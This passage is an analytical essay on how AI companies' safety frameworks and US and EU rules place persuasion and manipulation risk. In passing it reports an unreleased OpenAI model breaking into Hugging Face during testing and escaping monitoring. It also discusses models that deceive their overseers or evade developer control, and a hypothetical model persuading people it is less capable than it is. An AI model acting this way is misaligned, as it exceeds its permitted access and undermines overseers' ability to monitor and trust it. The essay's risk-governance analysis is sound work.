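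Jackson and colleagues also point out that there is no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has the best catalogues. When choosing scenarios, Murray and colleagues favour attacks that have been common in the past, which gives them better data but makes them less likely to include a kind of persuasion that only AI makes practical. They acknowledge that completely new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

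### Finding the missing steps

The easiest remedy is to trace pathways backward from the harm as well as forward from the capability, as Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. An assessor who starts from an AI system's knowledge of biology will mostly think of laboratory tasks, while one who starts from the release of a pathogen has to ask who had access to it and why they cooperated. A biologist could still trace the attack back to "obtained access" and stop there. A useful rule would be to continue until every step that depends on another person includes that person's reason for cooperating.

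The pairwise checks in the same framework can find combinations that a backward search misses. An assessor concerned about persuasion can save time by checking only the pairs that include it. These checks can reveal that persuasion and laboratory skill are dangerous together, but they do not give a probability for the combination.

Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category is meant to cover whatever the search has missed. The car experiments suggest that experts will make it too small, since the students' figures for "other" were about a third of what they should have been and the mechanics' figure was about half. It would be rash to double or triple an AI estimate on the basis of car repairs. It would be better to hide a known branch from half of the experts and measure how much of its probability they move to "other". Even a well-calibrated "other" category only adds alternative routes to the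 disaster. It can't correct a pathway that lacks a required step, and nobody can design a safeguard against an unspecified route.

Reviewers could be tested in a similar way. To check their review process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, in a model they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and the car experiments suggest that a wrong number is much easier to notice than a missing step. Repeating the test with the persuasion step deleted would be more informative. Murray and colleagues also worry that a finished model influences the experts who review it, and suggest having several experts build their own models first. Any step that appears in only one of the models would then be worth discussing.

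A backward search or a second model can find a missing step, but neither ensures that anyone measures that step properly or keeps its estimate up to date. Each step therefore needs a named owner who is responsible for its baseline, its probability with current AI systems, and the test used to estimate that probability. Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility of building risk models from shared components, which someone would have to maintain. A manipulation team could maintain the estimate of how capable the available persuaders are, and the biological and cyber teams could both use it. But that team would not know how laboratory staff react to an unusual request, so the biologists would have to own the step in which the persuader approaches a technician. An owner without a suitable test should record the step as unmeasured and give a wide range instead of relying on a hacking benchmark.

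Assigning owners to steps takes time from people who are already scarce, and it can't help with a step that nobody has found. A company that leaves manipulation out of its safety framework is also unlikely to assign them.

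## Where safety frameworks assess manipulation

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the results that would make them add safeguards or stop. A company's framework therefore largely determines whether anyone measures a model's persuasive ability before release. A framework can treat manipulation as a separate risk domain, as a step that the biological, cyber and other teams assess within their domains, or as both. A company can also handle manipulation outside its catastrophic-risk framework.

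The choice affects how much risk a company records for the same model. Suppose we add a fourth disaster to the invented example, a destabilised election, which needs the same persuader (S) and other conditions that have a probability of 0.1. AI again raises the probability of S from 0.15 to 0.2. The expected number of destabilised elections then rises by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the expected number of each of the other three disasters rises by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The total increase across all four disasters is 0.0125.

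| Where the company assesses manipulation | Recorded increase | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate domain that covers only the election | 0.005 | The other teams leave persuasion at its human baseline |
| A step inside the other domains | 0.0075 | Nobody assesses the election |
| Both, with each disaster counted once | 0.0125 | Nothing |
| Both, with the manipulation team counting every disaster that persuasion leads to | 0.02 | Three disasters count twice |
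| Outside the framework | 0 | Nobody records any of the increase |

Companies rarely add up probabilities like this. They set capability thresholds and test whether a model has reached them, so putting a capability in the wrong place usually leads to a missing test rather than a wrong total probability.

Frameworks also change quickly, so comparisons need dates. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, *Indicator Risk Identification*, covered version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 1.1 of Meta's. DeepMind moved to version 3.1 in April 2026, and Meta has since published version 2.

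### OpenAI's 2023 framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level of ability at almost no cost. It therefore defined each risk level by the kind of human persuasion that a model could make cheap.

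| Level | What the model's content can match |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Persuasion that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower in every category after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower.

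OpenAI treated persuasion in this framework as both a harm in itself and a step toward other harms. It justified the high level by citing the possible effect on elections, but compared the medium level to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which would help ordinary scammers and people who send targeted phishing messages. The dangers it listed at the critical level included extracting secrets. OpenAI also put its tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion rather than cybersecurity.

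OpenAI acknowledged that the four categories were "not necessarily independent" and would probably interact. It had grouped the risks for convenience and to keep the list short. Separate categories let specialists design the tests and safeguards for each one, and a rise in any single category was enough to trigger the company's commitments. OpenAI described the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for catastrophe. Overlap between them didn't cause double counting, because nobody added them together. If a phishing test set off both the persuasion and the cyber tripwires, the company would only duplicate some work.

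However, tripwires can miss combined increases in risk. Suppose a model doubles both the probability of a capable persuader, from 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability of the other steps of the biological attack, from 0.025 to 0.05. The risk of the attack rises fourfold, from 0.0025 to 0.01, but a persuasion team and a biology team would each see only a doubling. If each team rated its increase as medium, OpenAI could release the model under its 2023 rules, even though it expected the categories to interact.

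### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect on 15 April 2025 and dropped persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
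- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or cannot feasibly prevent it once it has started.

OpenAI stated that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, without specifying which ones they fail. It also gave reasons for dealing with persuasion elsewhere. It already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, it investigates influence operations, and it believes that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as the technical standards it is working on to record where content came from. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also lists restrictions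 on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

Whether persuasion fits the criteria depends largely on its role in the disaster. The table compares a destabilised election, where manipulation is the harm itself, with a biological attack, where manipulation is used to recruit an insider. The table's judgements are debatable.

| Criterion | Destabilised election | Recruitment for a biological attack |
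|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, since experiments measure opinions and small actions | Hardly, since nobody has a good test of recruitment |
| Severe | Doubtful, unless violence or economic collapse follows | Yes |
| Net new | Only if AI changes the scale or the cost | Only if AI changes who can do it or the cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Doubtful, since a country can sometimes hold the vote again | Yes |

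OpenAI's reasons apply much better to the election than to the recruitment. Content standards and rules about political campaigning are sensible responses to propaganda, but they would do little to stop a private conversation with a laboratory technician.

For recruitment, the best reason to leave persuasion out is that it is hard to measure, since the petition experiments suggest that a score on an opinion test might be a poor measure of it. But OpenAI has a second list, its Research Categories, partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. The list's general description also includes capabilities that could "contribute to" severe harm. Persuasion is not on this list, although it seems to fit both descriptions.

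OpenAI's framework still covers some manipulation under Long-range Autonomy, one of its Research Categories. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions sufficient for a severe threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". The category would cover a model that tricked an employee of the grid operator as part of an attack it was running by itself, but not a criminal's use of the same model to write the same message. Another Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, covers models that deceive the people or systems overseeing them.

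Persuasion plays a smaller part in the tracked categories. OpenAI's example of a biological evaluation covers whether a model can order materials over the internet, but neither it nor the company's 2024 experiment covers whether a model can recruit anyone. A model could reach the cyber thresholds by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, possibly with the help of deceptive messages, or by finding and exploiting software flaws, which does not involve persuasion.

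### The objection that persuasion may be irreversible

Soon after the change, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denied that this excuses OpenAI. Under the 2023 definition, a model at the critical level could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. Mowshowitz doubted that a society-wide response could cope with such a model, even with advance warning.

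The only technical ground Mowshowitz could find for the exclusion was the fifth criterion, that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Meta proposed this criterion first, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own. Mowshowitz conceded that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, a company has a good reason to leave it out of a framework about catastrophes. But persuasion might be impossible to stop because its victims would no longer want to stop it. A model at the critical level could presumably also convince the people who talk to it that it is not at that level. In summary, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's concerns about persuasion "mundane and reversible", but said the threat might not remain so.

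The existing experiments give Mowshowitz's argument limited support, since most of AI's effect on opinions had faded within ten months. But the argument is about much more persuasive models than those tested, and a company that waits for evidence of irreversible persuasion may get it too late.

Mowshowitz could have challenged the fifth criterion without assuming such a powerful model. In the biological attack, the insider might regret helping within a week, but the pathogen would already be spreading. The pathogen makes the harm irreversible, so the ordinary persuasive ability of present models could be enough. OpenAI's biological category already covers that harm, but its thresholds concern technical help with making a weapon, so a model that was only better at recruiting people would not meet them.

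OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's reasons concerned cybersecurity. Its Astra model appeared to be close to the critical cyber threshold, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold.

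OpenAI's new monitoring system was not running on the model that escaped in the breach because, according to the company's chief scientist, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. That system monitors models during training and tool use, whereas OpenAI's plans for manipulation depend on monitoring users after release. But both require someone to decide in advance how closely to watch a given model, and a company that doesn't measure persuasive ability has less to base that decision on.

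### Google DeepMind's separate threshold

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months after OpenAI, announcing a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level as a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with it, and if it is reasonable to expect additional harm at a severe scale as a result.

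DeepMind presented the threshold as a way to apply its research on how AI manipulation works. When a model reaches a relevant threshold, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public. A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

Because it refers to "additional" expected harm, this is a test of uplift, which is better than a test of persuasiveness alone. However, linking DeepMind's experimental results to severe harm still requires a risk model, and the announcement gives no number for "severe scale".

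The definition also fits some plots better than others. A military crisis in which a model convinces officials of a false threat is clearly a high-stakes context. Recruiting one insider fits less clearly, because a model could do this without being able to change people's behaviour systematically. The definition also refers to interactions with the model, and the employee in the grid attack might only read a single message that the model wrote and a criminal sent. It is unclear whether that counts as an interaction.

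DeepMind's published studies cover reasonable topics for studying manipulation as a danger to the public, but none involves a setting much like a laboratory, a control room or a military headquarters. If King is right that success in one domain does not predict success in another, a reassuring result about savings decisions gives the biology team little information about recruitment.

A separate domain can therefore lead the other teams to assume that someone else has dealt with persuasion. In the invented example, raising S from 0.15 to 0.2 makes every disaster a third more likely. A manipulation team could reasonably judge that this increase was well below its threshold for severe harm, while the biology team never heard about it. DeepMind may reduce this problem with the Tracked Capability Levels added in version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. Flynn and colleagues describe these as a way to spot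 less extreme risks sooner, in certain domains. A lower warning level for manipulation would help the other teams even if manipulation alone remained far from catastrophic.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also reports persuasion results separately, but its tests of one language model persuading another would be of little use to a biology team that needs to know how well models persuade people.

Version 2 of Meta's framework names only chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks, so it can cover persuasion only as a step in one of these. A phishing message would fit in the cyber domain and recruiting an insider in the biological one, if the teams think to include them. A false alarm in a military crisis would not clearly fit in any of them, unless the model had escaped human control.

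### The EU Code lists it as a risk and as a source

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes manipulation twice. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Code's chapter on the most capable models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to identify and assess "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that every signatory has to cover four specified risks, which are harmful manipulation, cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control.

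Appendix 1 of the chapter then lists sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive". The Code defines a source as a factor that could give rise to a systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors". This definition closely matches the distinction between a capability and a harm. Persuasive ability could lead to harmful manipulation by itself, or combine with biological knowledge and lead to an epidemic.

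The appendix can also accommodate persuasion's third role, as a risk factor. Among the sources it lists is the vulnerability of the environment a model might affect, such as the social environment. It also states that a systemic risk can trigger others or set off a chain reaction. A country where nobody trusts the news could be vulnerable in this sense, and a successful manipulation campaign could make it more vulnerable.

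Listing persuasion both as a source and as part of a specified risk is not double counting. A company can enter persuasive ability once as a source, draw a pathway from it to each of the four specified risks, and count the damage only under the risk where it occurs, as in a register with outcomes in rows and capabilities in columns. But a company could also enter the same epidemic under both CBRN and harmful manipulation. Nothing in the Code's glossary or its lists of risk types and sources rules this out, and according to the appendix, the types of risk overlap in some cases.

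Such a rule would be useful because companies must decide whether both individual and aggregate systemic risks are acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They can express their estimates as probabilities, scores or words. A company that estimates its cyber risk as a probability and its manipulation risk as "moderate" cannot add the two, so its judgement about the aggregate may be little more than an impression. The company would do better to describe in words how the four risks depend on the same persuader, even if it had no reliable figure.

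METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025, last updated in November 2025) to show how a company might follow the Code. The template is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, and METR states that it does not represent METR's own recommendations. Under the template, the developer must always assess the Code's four risks and judge "overall systemic risk" as well as each risk. An earlier draft from August 2025 also included persuasion and deception among the capabilities to consider when looking for further risks.

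The template defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". In the invented example, the second group includes the officials in the military crisis. A laboratory technician or an employee with a password is harder to fit into the definition, since neither is normally a high-stakes decision-maker. The developer would have to assess the steps involving them in the CBRN and cyber domains.

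### OpenAI's second framework

Manipulation returned to an OpenAI framework on 28 May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and its commitments under the EU Code. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) also stated at the time that the Preparedness Framework, which does not cover manipulation, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

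The new document's definition centres on public opinion. It begins with the strategic distortion of human behaviour, which could cover almost any deception, but its examples are all coordinated campaigns, such as influence operations and election interference. The military crisis fits the opening words better than the examples, and recruiting a single insider hardly resembles a campaign.

OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm and describes three tiers of capability for the other three risks, but does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the field is new, and it believes that monitoring models after release may be a better response than testing them beforehand.

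This domain therefore has a name but no threshold. OpenAI decides whether it can accept a remaining risk partly by reviewing the tiers for each category, and without tiers the reviewers have no level of ability at which to require anything. Improving S from 0.15 to 0.2, or even to 0.9, would not move the model to a higher tier. Either improvement could still affect the decision through the company's general judgement or reports of misuse.

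The two documents also set different thresholds for severity. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. If a model's persuasion materially contributed to an attack that killed 500 people, the death toll would meet the newer framework's threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

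### What the American laws would reach

The figure of 50 deaths comes from California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Any of the three invented disasters would easily exceed it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also requires the model to contribute to the harm in one of a few listed ways, and this requirement matters more for persuasion. The model can give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. It can, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user.

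In the biological attack, a model that helped with the laboratory work would meet the definition whether or not it also recruited the insider. If all it did was recruit the insider, it would meet the definition only if persuading a technician to take part counts as expert-level help with creating a weapon. Those words more naturally describe technical help, though a lawyer could argue that they cover recruitment too, since the plot would have failed without it.

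In the grid attack, the definition would cover a model that deceived the employee and broke into the network by itself. It would probably not cover a model that wrote the deceptive message for human attackers who did everything else, because they were directing it. OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy category similarly includes social engineering only if the model acts without human direction.

The definition's clearest gap is the military crisis. Suppose a government uses a model to convince a rival's officials that an attack is under way, and 100,000 people die in the resulting war. The deaths would more than satisfy the first part of the definition, but the way the model contributed to them is not on the definition's list. The model did not help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or evade anyone's control, and its users directed everything it did. A destabilised election without deaths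 or property damage would not satisfy even the first part.

New York's RAISE Act, as the state's legislature passed it in June 2025, was broader in one respect. The harm had to reach at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the developer's model only had to cause or materially enable it through the creation or use of a CBRN weapon. The model didn't have to provide expert help, so the act would more easily cover one that acted as a recruiter. It also covered models that committed certain crimes without meaningful human intervention, including soliciting someone else to commit a crime. But it excluded harm by an intervening human unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the developer could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Nearly every persuasion pathway has an intervening human, because persuasion works by getting someone else to act.

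The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it to more closely match California's law. California's narrower definition is therefore probably the better guide to how both states will treat persuasion.

Companies can assess more risks than these laws require. For example, OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk uses California's figures but does not limit them to the listed acts. But a company that built its framework only around the statutory list would have little reason to test whether its model could persuade officials to go to war.

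### The best case for each placement

OpenAI has the strongest reasons for keeping persuasion outside a catastrophic-risk framework. An influence operation depends on fake accounts, the platforms that spread its messages and the public's reaction, none of which a company can observe by testing a model in advance. Monitoring can reveal the operation as it happens, and rules against political manipulation apply whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI also deliberately sets a high bar for severity so that the worst dangers get proportionate attention. A framework that included every misuse of persuasion could distract its staff from engineered pandemics. These reasons are most convincing for public campaigns on a company's own service, where the company can see what users are doing, and less convincing for models that people can download and run privately.

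Treating persuasion as a step inside other domains fits the reasoning behind OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy category, which concerns whether a model can complete the attack and counts social engineering "when needed". Testing a whole attack has a considerable advantage over testing its parts separately. If a model deceives the employee and then the control-room operator in the same exercise, the result already includes any dependence between the two deceptions, so nobody has to estimate it. The test also accounts for alternatives to deception, such as finding a software flaw. Cyber teams can run such exercises with volunteers and simulated networks. Biology teams would find this much harder, since they can't ethically test whether a model could recruit real technicians for a real attack.

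Making manipulation a separate domain means that specialists handle it. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, when it wanted people with relevant expertise to design the tests and safeguards for each category. Biologists are unlikely to know how to run an experiment with thousands of participants, or how to tell manipulation from ordinary argument. DeepMind's threshold also sets a point at which the company has to review the evidence before a release, including evidence of harms that no weapons or cyber team would look for. For example, a framework limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control would not require anyone to test whether a model could move large numbers of people towards ruinous financial decisions.

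The EU Code supports doing both, because it treats harmful manipulation as worth preventing for its own sake and persuasive ability as something that can contribute to other disasters. A company that follows this approach needs its teams to share one estimate of the available persuaders and agree on which team counts each death. This takes more work than any of the alternatives, but in the invented example, only this approach can record the full increase of 0.0125.
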